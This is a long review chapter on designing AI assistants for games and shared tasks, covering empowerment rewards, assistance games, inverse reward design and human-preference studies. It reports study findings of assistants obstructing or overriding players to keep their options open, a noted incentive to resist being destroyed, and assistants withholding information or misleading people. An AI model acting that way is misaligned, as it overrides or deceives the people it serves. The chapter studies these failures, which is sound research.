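Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tested this idea in a small grid with a door. The player starts on one side and tries to reach an apple on the other, and the door stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. The assistant receives no information about the apple. Its reward measures the player's "choice", in the simplest version by counting the positions the player could reach within a fixed number of steps. Opening the door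 lets the player reach more positions, so the assistant learned to stand on the switch, and the player got the apple. The assistant learned nothing useful when it was trained with a short horizon and heavy discounting of later steps.

### Measuring options in bits

A count of reachable positions includes places where the player might end up by luck. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used a measure called empowerment, which counts only the player's own influence:

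$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S'), \qquad I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions the player might take from situation $s$, and $S'$ is where the player ends up. $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty in bits, which equals $\log_2 n$ for $n$ equally likely outcomes. The mutual information $I(A;S')$ is how much learning the player's actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the player could assign probabilities to the possible action sequences.

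Suppose the player can reach four places, each by a reliable route. An observer who doesn't know the player's actions faces four equally likely outcomes, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the actions removes all of it, so empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant opens a door to four more places, empowerment rises to $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

Now suppose the floor is slippery. Half the time the player goes where they intended, and otherwise they slide to one of the original four places at random. The player can still reach all four, so the count stays the same, but empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.45.

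A door also adds no empowerment if it leads nowhere new. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors around a person. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two usable doors that lead to different places.

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in most games, so researchers train on a substitute that is faster to compute. Franzmeyer and colleagues used the entropy of the player's next move in their larger games. For their test with people, Du and colleagues simulated ten random futures from each situation and measured how widely the end points varied.

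*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the player's moves and the future, calculated for the player's actual behaviour instead of the best possible mix of actions. One network learns to predict the future from the player's latest move, and another learns to predict it without knowing the move. The assistant gets more reward when the first network gives the actual future a higher probability than the second does.

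In the door example, effective empowerment stays at 2 bits if the player keeps choosing evenly among the first four places and never uses the new door. If the player always heads for the same place, it is zero however many doors are open, because an observer learns nothing new from the player's moves. The assistant could therefore find it hardest to earn a reward when the player knows exactly what they want.

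### Why more options might mean more of what the player wants

Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on a theorem about agents that pursue randomly chosen goals. If one action can lead to every kind of future that another can, plus some others, the first is more likely to be the best choice. They stress that this holds on average and doesn't guarantee that any particular player wants more choice.

Myers and colleagues prove a direct link to reward under four assumptions:

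- The player's possible rewards are spread evenly over every situation in the game.
- The player can eventually reach every situation.
- The player is noisily rational, choosing better actions more often, with $\beta$ setting how strongly.
- The assistant gives enough weight to the distant future.

Under these assumptions,

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where $J$ is the player's return averaged over all the rewards they might have, $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment and $e$ is about 2.718. More empowerment raises the minimum that the average can take. The average itself need not rise, and a particular player could still lose.

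Much depends on the first assumption. If the player is equally likely to want any of the eight places, opening the door raises the chance that they can reach the right one from 50% to 100%. If there is a 95% chance that they want one of the original four, opening it raises the chance only from 95% to 100%. Empowerment rises by one bit in both cases, so in the second case the assistant would overrate opening the door compared with any other useful thing it could do.

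When the assistant has little idea of the player's goal, ignoring the goal can work better than guessing it. Du and colleagues placed a simulated player in the middle of a grid, with a block on each side that only the assistant could move. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded when the true goal was one of them, but in only 55% of trials when it was not, because it sometimes put a block on the goal and left the player waiting beside it. The empowerment assistant, which ignored the goal, succeeded every time, though the player took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the other assistant had the true goal among its candidates.

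Myers and colleagues tested their version with a cloned player in Overcooked. In the Cramped Room kitchen, the team scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that inferred the player's reward. The team scored only 5 with an assistant trained on Du and colleagues' measure, so a stand-in for empowerment that works in a simple grid may fail in a busier game. In another kitchen, Myers and colleagues' assistant waited for the player to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full.

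Du and colleagues also tested their method with 20 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. A copilot program shared the controls but couldn't see the landing site. One copilot trained on a reward for successful landings, and the other also received a small empowerment bonus. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. They also found parts of the task easier with the bonus. Some said that copilot gave them less control over the side thrusters, but it kept the craft steadier, which helped them steer to the site.

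### When options and wishes come apart

If the player shut the door to keep a monster out, an assistant that looks far enough ahead might leave it shut, because a defeated character can't go anywhere. In a game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that assistants rewarded for giving the player more choice protected the player from pursuers better than assistants trained on the player's own reward. They attribute this to the choice reward giving more frequent feedback. But if the player shut the door for quiet, the assistant still earns an extra bit for opening it.

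This reward can also lead the assistant to obstruct a player who has nearly finished, because finishing often means giving up options. Franzmeyer and colleagues put the apple at the end of a narrow corridor, where the player could get it without help. With a short horizon, the assistant blocked the entrance to keep the player out of a place with so few options. A longer horizon fixed this, but it might not if reaching the goal ended the game. If the player has 2 bits of empowerment at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the assistant's return is 20 for keeping them busy forever and only 2 for letting them finish after one step.

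Something similar happened with the spacecraft when Du and colleagues made the empowerment bonus too large. The copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground, so this looks like a plain case of Goodhart's law.

The reward also works poorly for a player who wants company. A companion who walks beside the player opens no new routes and may block one in a narrow passage. When the assistant behaved well in the corridor test, it moved to a distant square. That would have done little to please the Honor of Kings participant who felt isolated among the Wukong agents.

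Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children. People often give up options to get something they value more, and a reward based only on the number of options penalizes every such commitment.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code completions. Such assistants often write a long block of code based on a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to fix. The researchers wanted theirs to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

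The researchers took finished programs, cut each one at a random point and used a language model to calculate how likely the actual continuation was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold. In the test with people, the threshold was 1 in 16, or 6.25%. If the model gives each token (a word or part of one) an 80% chance, a stretch of twelve tokens has a probability of 6.9%, and a thirteenth token lowers it to 5.5%, which is below the threshold.

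The connection with empowerment comes from an inequality. If $A$ is the programmer's next token and $F$ is the future text, then

$$I(A; F) = H(A) - H(A \mid F) \le H(A)$$

When the next token is easy to predict, $H(A)$ is small, so typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program. The assistant may as well type it. Calculating $H(A)$ exactly would require the programmer's own probabilities. Ellis and colleagues instead use the language model's probabilities, and only for the text that actually came next.

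This makes the threshold a proxy for a proxy, since the language model's surprise stands in for empowerment, which stands in for what the programmer wants. A choice between two equally likely variable names counts for one bit, the same as a choice between two equally likely algorithms. If a programmer has an unusual plan, the model may also predict routine code where the programmer faces a real decision, and the assistant will then fill in the usual solution. The training data came from a language model's attempts at programming-contest problems, so the assistant had no human decisions from which to learn where to stop.

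Eighteen people then worked on a Python problem for 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained version limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither they nor the researcher knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more (p = 0.015 on a one-sided test, or about 0.03 on a two-sided test). Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained one. Eleven found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

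The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, 38% fewer than the other's 333, and they were about half as long. Participants therefore had about a third as much suggested text to read, and some may have liked the trained assistant for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would be an assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions but stopped at arbitrary points. Tests with simulated programmers offer some evidence that the stopping points matter. For two of the three models tested, limiting an untrained assistant to 10 tokens produced a similar acceptance rate but fewer correct programs.

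### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that widens one person's options may narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in five-by-five grids with a player, an assistant and a bystander whom the assistant was not told to help. The player and the bystander were simulated, and each walked towards a series of goals while the assistant moved boxes. Yang and colleagues counted a grid as harmful if the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 grids for each row of the table.

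| What the assistant can do | Harmful grids when it maximises the player's empowerment | Harmful grids when it pursues the player's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range across all conditions is 27% to 96%, but for assistants that maximise empowerment it is 27% to 56%. The 96% comes from assistants that inferred the player's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them.

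In one grid, an empowerment assistant could push boxes but not pull them, and it stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, the assistant left a bystander trapped in a corner because the player's goal never appeared there. This second case counts as harm only because the assistant is compared with a random one, which would sometimes have moved the box. The percentages don't measure how much influence each bystander lost. Real bystanders might complain or find a way around the problem, but the simulated ones never changed their approach.

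Yang and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the player's, with equal weight. Among 106 grids where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The player's reward fell significantly.

### A fair measure over many people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that gives extra weight to whoever has the fewest options. It is a theoretical proposal, without experiments so far. They first measure each person's power by the goals that person could achieve:

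$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

Here $C_h(g)$ is the chance that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ if they tried, discounted for delay. The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, four certain goals give 2 bits, as before, but four goals with a 50% chance each give 0.

The measure also allows for people's mistakes. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many choices as possible, whereas this one stops at about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ items, where $\beta$ is again how reliably the person chooses well. The menu can still be long. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the score peaks at about 19 items, where the person picks the one they want only 53% of the time. With four items they would get it right 87% of the time, but the score would be 1.6 bits instead of 2.4.

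Heitzig and Potham then combine everyone's power into a single number:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

A higher $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), recommends a value of at least 1 to protect a person's "last" bit of power.

Suppose opening the door lets the player reach four more places but cuts a bystander off from two of the four they could reach. The results below are for $\xi = 1$.

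| | Player's bits | Bystander's bits | Sum | Fair measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door shut | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Door open | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |

An assistant that works only for the player opens the door, and one that maximises the sum has no preference. One that maximises the fair measure keeps the door shut. No number of extra places for the player would change that, because the fair measure stays below 1 while the bystander has only 1 bit.

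If the reward also includes other people's options, a player with fewer options than the people nearby would get most of the assistant's help, but if the player had more, the help would often go to others. The designer also has to decide whose options to include. In Honor of Kings, defeating human opponents takes away their options, so an assistant rewarded for those options might try less hard to win.

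Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant might have an incentive to resist being destroyed, or to mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. They also suggest a compromise on ignoring people's goals, in which the assistant gives more weight to the goals a person seems likely to have and updates those weights as it watches them. If a player kept shutting the door, the assistant could then learn that the places behind it matter little to that player.

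## Learning the reward from the player, or letting the player set it

An assistant can begin to learn what a player wants by watching what the player does, such as shutting the same door every time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) bases a model of helping on this kind of learning, and later papers call the model the assistance game. The player and the assistant share a reward that only the player knows, so the assistant starts with a probability for each reward the player might have and updates these probabilities as it watches.

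The assistant learns the player's tastes without adopting them. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The designer no longer has to write a proxy such as kills and assists, but must supply the possible rewards and a model of how a player would act under each one.

### Acting now or waiting for another move

Suppose an Overcooked player wants either tomato soup or onion soup, and the assistant considers both equally likely. The player takes a step towards the tomatoes. According to the assistant's model, someone who wants tomato soup does this 80% of the time, and someone who wants onion soup does it 20% of the time, perhaps on the way to fetch a dish. The probability of tomato soup is now

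$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Suppose adding the right ingredient is worth 10 to the player and adding the wrong one is worth -20, because it ruins the soup. Before the player moved, adding a tomato was worth $5 - 10 = -5$ on average, so the assistant did better to do nothing. After the move, adding a tomato is worth $8 - 4 = 4$ on average.

The assistant could also wait for one more step. There is a 68% chance that the player will step towards the tomatoes again, which would raise the probability to 94% and make adding a tomato worth about 8.2. Otherwise the two steps cancel out and the assistant does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 5.6, minus any reward lost to the delay. The assistant should wait if that loss is less than 1.6, even though its reward contains no separate rule about being careful. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a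 block-building task, where guessing late limits the help and guessing wrong early is counterproductive.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply this calculation to language-model assistants, which can ask questions as well as observe. Their assistant estimates how well it would do after hearing the answer, subtracts the burden on the user of reading and replying, and asks only if the result is better than what it expects from acting immediately. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often found that asking first brought no benefit. Another language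 model simulated the users in these tests, so the results don't show how much real people mind the questions.

Players also have a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot initially treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

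If $\theta$ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. One of each is the better choice whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. An assistant that assumes players always do what is best for the task at hand will therefore misread players who are trying to show it what they value.

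### Reading a weight table as evidence

Designers can also apply this approach to a proxy they have already written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as a clue to the true one. It assumes that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)$$

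Here $\tilde w$ is the table of weights the designer wrote, and $w$ is a candidate for the true weights. The event counts $\tilde\phi$ are what an agent following the written table would produce in the situations the designer considered, so $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ is the true value of that behaviour if $w$ is right. A higher $\beta$ means the designer is better at writing rewards. The method compares the written table with others the designer could have chosen, then infers a probability for each $w$. If two candidates would have led to the same behaviour in those situations, the written table is little evidence for one over the other.

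The main test was a grid called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for crossing dirt and grass to reach a target, and the test map added lava, which the designer had never considered. A robot that took the reward literally could drive through it. With inverse reward design, any weight on lava fitted the training map equally well, so the robot planned for the worst plausible weight and went around the lava.

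The same reasoning applies to a game. Suppose a designer rewards assists at 1 point each and tests this reward table in matches where every assist also rescues a friend. A typical match has 8 of each. Giving 1 point per rescue instead, or half a point for each assist and each rescue, would have worked just as well in those matches, so all three tables remain plausible. The assistant then discovers two new strategies, scored below relative to a typical match.

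| Strategy | If assists matter | If rescues matter | If both count half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase fights: 14 assists, no rescues | +6 | −8 | −1 |
| Stay near the friend: 10 assists, 10 rescues | +2 | +2 | +2 |

An assistant that takes the written reward table literally will favour chasing fights. If it instead plans for the worst plausible table, it stays near the friend, which would please the protective player from the Honor of Kings example.

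This works only if the program records rescues in some form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't perform well unless the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward. The robot still avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings, but it did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Planning for the worst case also makes an assistant avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. If the designer had tested the table only with agents that ignored the player, almost any way of helping would be unfamiliar, and a cautious assistant might not help at all. The experiments also did not involve human designers, whose mistakes may not follow the assumed pattern.

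Asking the player could resolve some of the uncertainty. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot work out which features a person's teaching left unclear, ask the person to compare options that differ in those features, and explain what to look at. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with people, both the choice of questions and the explanations helped the robot recover the reward. An assistant unsure whether assists or rescues matter could ask the player to choose between the two strategies in the table.

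### Helping to build an unseen house

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with around ten or fewer possible rewards. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use a building game based on Minecraft with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the player sees the blueprint of the house, but both the player and the assistant can place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each correct placement or removal earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1.

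The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and it built none of the house on average. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong because it didn't know the goal, so it learned to stop placing them. The shared reward also depended on what the player did, so it was hard to tell whether the assistant's own actions had helped. Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks and adding a training signal for correct placement raised its share of the house to 7%. The researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the player from building to place the blocks itself.

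Their own method separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero knows how each move changes the board and who has won. The assistant doesn't know what the player will do next or which blocks are right, so its neural network learns to predict four things:

- which action the assistant should take
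- how much reward is still to come
- which type of block belongs in each position
- what the player will do next

Before moving, the program simulates many possible futures. In each one it tries an assistant action, draws a player action from its predictions, and scores the result using its current guesses about the house. If the network gives a 70% chance that a position needs a wooden block, placing one there scores $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The network then trains to imitate the choices from this search and to predict the actual house and the player's actual moves.

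In tests with a cloned player, this assistant built 27% of the house. The player placed or broke 158 blocks, compared with 200 when building alone, and 80% of the house was finished instead of 71%. The trained network did equally well without searching during play, so extra computation during play doesn't explain its advantage over PPO. A version without memory contributed nothing, presumably because it couldn't combine clues from the player's earlier moves.

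The assistant also needed a good simulated player. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced human helper, and compared eight models. The table shows how much of the house the real people and three of the models finished when building alone.

| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to maximise reward (PPO) | 79% | 99% | 100% |
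| Cloned from all the records | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Cloned, with added planning | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising player built far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The clone predicted them well but built slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The third model uses search to look for rewarding actions while staying close to what the clone would do. Laidlaw and colleagues chose it to train the assistant they tested with people. They picked the search setting that controls this balance partly because it matched people's building speed.

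In that test, sixteen people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour one condition, and didn't tell participants which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0, with margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone.

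Participants particularly liked how the assistant learned from corrections. If it placed several wrong blocks and the player broke one or two, it often removed the rest.

This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from what a player does. But the goal was a blueprint the researchers had assigned. The $10^{400}$ possibilities are all arrangements of blocks, so they don't include whether the player wants to build the roof personally. The researchers counted fewer player actions as a benefit, and someone who plays Minecraft because they enjoy building might disagree. The same problem came up in the coin scene.

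### Where the proxy comes back

An assistance game removes the fixed proxy reward but still relies on the designer's assumptions. If the true reward is missing from the list of possible rewards, more evidence can make the assistant more confident in a wrong answer. In the soup example, if the player simply enjoys the walk to the tomatoes, the assistant is still more than 98% sure after three steps that they want tomato soup. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses empowerment partly to avoid such errors.

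Some newer systems don't need a complete list of goals in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) uses a language model to write possible goals in plain language and revise them during a conversation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) infers goals from what people say and do, and has the robot ask questions only when necessary. A player could say "I want to protect my friend", and the assistant could add that to its candidate goals. The assistant could still miss a goal that the player never mentions and the language model doesn't generate.

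The model of how players act can be wrong too. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes. At one point, a block on the side fits both shapes, while a block on top fits only shape A. The person wants shape B and puts a block on the side. The robot assumes that people just get on with the task, so it expects someone who wants A to choose the side half the time and someone who wants B to choose it every time. If its initial belief in B was $b$, its new belief is

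$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.3$, this is only 0.46, so the robot keeps building shape A. Whenever $b$ is below one third, no move the person can make will stop it.

The remedy is for the robot to treat moves as deliberate signals. A player who wanted A could have made that obvious by putting a block on top, so the robot takes a block on the side to mean B. But a player who wanted A might put a block on the side without thinking about the robot, and the robot would wrongly infer B. Earlier work raised this concern. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot is at least more responsive, because the player can always steer it to either shape.

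*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient methods with performance guarantees for pairs who play many rounds. Over time, the pair's average result approaches at least 63% of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The guarantee depends on the person also following a set algorithm, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary players.

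Preferences can also change during play, but the original model keeps the player's reward fixed. In the soup example, each step towards the tomatoes multiplies the assistant's odds on tomato soup by four. A player who takes ten of these steps and then tires of tomatoes has to take ten steps the other way just to bring the assistant back to even odds.

Beginners are a harder case because they may still be finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were learning which options were best. In almost every case, they did worse with an assistant that ignored this learning than with no assistant. An assistant that assumed the wrong kind of learning usually did better than one that assumed none, but sometimes it still failed to help.

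### An assistant that hides information

The examples so far assume that both sides can see everything that happens. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and prove that even an assistant with exactly the person's goals sometimes has to interfere with what the person sees. An assistant interferes when it chooses an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world. They found three reasons for such interference.

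The assistant may know something it can convey only by withholding other information. In one example, someone asks for a list of ten versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the person's other programs. If it can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.

An assistant may mislead a person to learn their preferences. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers that both have strong ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose for them between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics. The assistant can make one of the current options look like a graphics machine and see which one the person picks. This gives the person a false belief about that computer, but it helps the assistant make better choices for them later.

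The third reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues model a person who makes more errors when the options are close in value. Suppose one setting is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and the person earns about 3.93. With the manual, the person often chooses wrongly when the difference is only 1, and earns about 3.86 on average. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual, although the advantage is small.

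Some of these incentives disappear if the two sides can talk freely. Emmons and colleagues prove that with unlimited free communication in both directions, at least one best solution involves no interference, even if the person takes everything they see at face value. Hiding options can also be informative, since someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. That doesn't justify the disguised computer, which misleads anyone who just picks the option they prefer.

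The researchers also simulated a choice among five products in which the person and the assistant each knew different facts. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, effectively choosing for them. When the assistant knew nothing that the person didn't, hiding any product lowered the reward.

This interference is for the player's benefit, but a real assistant can only estimate what the player wants and how often they make mistakes. If it underestimates the player, the same reasoning will lead it to hide options they would have used well, and they may never notice. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when interference happens and letting them override it.

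### Letting players choose how a partner behaves

A player could also control the assistant's behaviour from the start. McDonald and Gonzalez trained an Overcooked partner whose reward included adjustable weights for delivering dishes, putting onions in pots and plating soup. The training program drew new weights at random for each game and gave them to the agent as input, so it learned to adjust its play to them. Hidden-Utility Self-Play hides similar weights from the assistant, whereas here the player can set them. Participants could set two controls, one for onions and one for plating and delivery together, each to "discourage", "neutral" or "encourage".

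In a first experiment, 59 people played with the controls hidden and set to neutral. In four of the five kitchens, pairs with the new partner still served more soup than pairs with an ordinary self-play agent, and people preferred the new partner. The exception was Forced Coordination, where all the adjustable jobs belong to the same cook.

A second experiment with 116 people tested the controls. Each person played in two kitchens, with three rounds for each of three partners. They could set the first partner's behaviour. The second partner's settings were fixed but visible, and the third's were hidden. After every round they rated the partner on a 21-point scale, and in a tenth round they played with whichever partner they chose. They earned a bonus for each dish.

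The table shows how much each factor changed the ratings. The comparisons between partners use the hidden-settings partner as the baseline and adjust for the score.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but fixed settings | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Settings the player chose | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each extra dish served | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Choosing the settings increased people's enjoyment of the partner slightly more than one extra dish did. Seeing fixed settings made the partner more predictable, but the small gains in effectiveness and enjoyment could be due to chance. People also rated a partner higher when it followed its settings, especially if they had chosen those settings. In all five kitchens, the controllable partner was the most popular choice for the final round.

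Some players gave up points to get the behaviour they chose. In three kitchens, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored equally well or better. In Counter Circuit, players split between two settings that both scored below the best one. Most players encouraged every adjustable job only in Forced Coordination, where the partner had to do them all.

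McDonald and Gonzalez take the first pattern as a sign that people value a predictable partner more than the highest score. That is plausible, but participants had only three rounds per kitchen to try out the controls. Some may not have known which settings scored best, in which case they weren't knowingly accepting a lower score.

### Styles in commercial games

*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026), from Sony, extends this idea to large commercial games. The agent's reward is

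$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \theta_i\, r_i$$

where each $r_i$ rewards a style of play and the user sets its weight $\theta_i$ after training. In the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West, the researchers tested 20 styles against 19 kinds of enemy in 57,000 battles. The styles included fighting at close range, setting traps and avoiding a favourite weapon. The agent usually did most of its damage in the requested way, and when the user asked for a different weapon, it switched in less than a second on average.

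Some styles clearly reduced performance. As the weight on close combat rose, the win rate could fall from nearly 100% to 40%. In the racing game Gran Turismo, an agent could reduce fuel use or tyre wear enough to go up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but at the maximum saving it was two or three seconds slower per lap. Because the weights can vary continuously, the user can choose how much performance to give up.

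The settings can still misrepresent what the user wants. One style rewarded the agent for removing parts from enemy machines. The researchers counted a part as removed whether the agent detached it or destroyed it, so the agent learned to fire explosives that blew off several parts at once. It removed about twice as many parts as it did with other styles. But a user who expected careful, precise shots would be disappointed, and turning the setting up would only produce more explosions.

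The researchers evaluated these agents without a human study, and each agent controls the main character instead of helping a human player. The results therefore show that one agent can follow many settings in a complex game, but not that players would enjoy having it as a teammate.

### Choosing between control and inference

If the player sets the reward directly, the designer doesn't need a model that explains the player's behaviour. A player who is tired of tomatoes can change a setting once instead of taking ten steps towards the onions. The player also knows what they have asked for, so they can tell when the assistant isn't doing it. This is harder with an assistant that acts on hidden guesses.

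The controls are limited to what the designer thought of. If a game's settings cover only kills, assists and resources, a player who wants to protect a friend can't set that as a goal. Players also have to know what they want and guess what each setting will do, which may be hard for a beginner. Each added setting gives them more to learn and adjust.

An assistant can infer wishes that no setting covers, provided its candidates include them. When inference works, as it did for much of the building in Minecraft, it also requires less effort from the player. But when it goes wrong, the player may have no obvious way to correct it, as with the robot that kept building the wrong shape.

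A designer could combine the two approaches by letting the assistant guess and giving the player an easy way to overrule it. The Minecraft assistant did this to some extent. When it built a wall too tall and the player broke a block, the player was both correcting the assistant and giving it evidence of the height they wanted. The assistant then lowered the rest of the wall, without anyone having to create a setting for wall height.

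## Testing the assistant with real players

When a Minecraft player breaks a block that the assistant placed, the assistant learns something about the house but not whether the player is glad to have help. To find out, researchers let people play with several partners and ask which they prefer. Many also look for something a program can count that predicts these preferences, because the count could stand in for the player during training.

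### Similar scores and a clear favourite

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested two AI partners with 29 people, most of them experienced players. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game through reinforcement learning, using a method meant to stop it from inventing private codes. Each person played three games with each partner without knowing which was which.

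People's scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more and found it easier to understand. Three people scored 24 of the 25 possible points in a game with Other-Play, but all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

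Experienced players disliked Other-Play most, while beginners rated the two partners about equally. One participant said of a hint to the agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people reported little mental effort with Other-Play because they had given up trying to work with it, so a designer who took low effort as a sign of good help would have counted this in the agent's favour.

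A test with 29 people could miss a real difference in average score, especially since Hanabi scores depend on which cards are dealt. But random variation in the averages can't explain why people who did much better with Other-Play still preferred the other partner.

### Eight partners and 241 players

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, then looked for measures that would predict such preferences. Of their eight Hanabi agents, one moved at random, two followed written rules and five had learned the game. Three of those five used Off-Belief Learning. The simplest treats a partner's past moves as carrying no hidden meaning, and the more advanced versions infer more from them.

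Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was practice. They then rated each agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities. Six of the answers made up a "teamwork rating" of up to 35. Participants received \$5 plus \$1 for each point of their average score.

The agents also played 125 games with each agent in a larger pool. From these games the researchers calculated measures that need no human player. One is the variety of an agent's moves:

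$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of turns on which the agent makes move $x$, and there are 20 possible moves. An agent that always makes the same move has a variety of 0, and one that uses all 20 equally has a variety of about 3.

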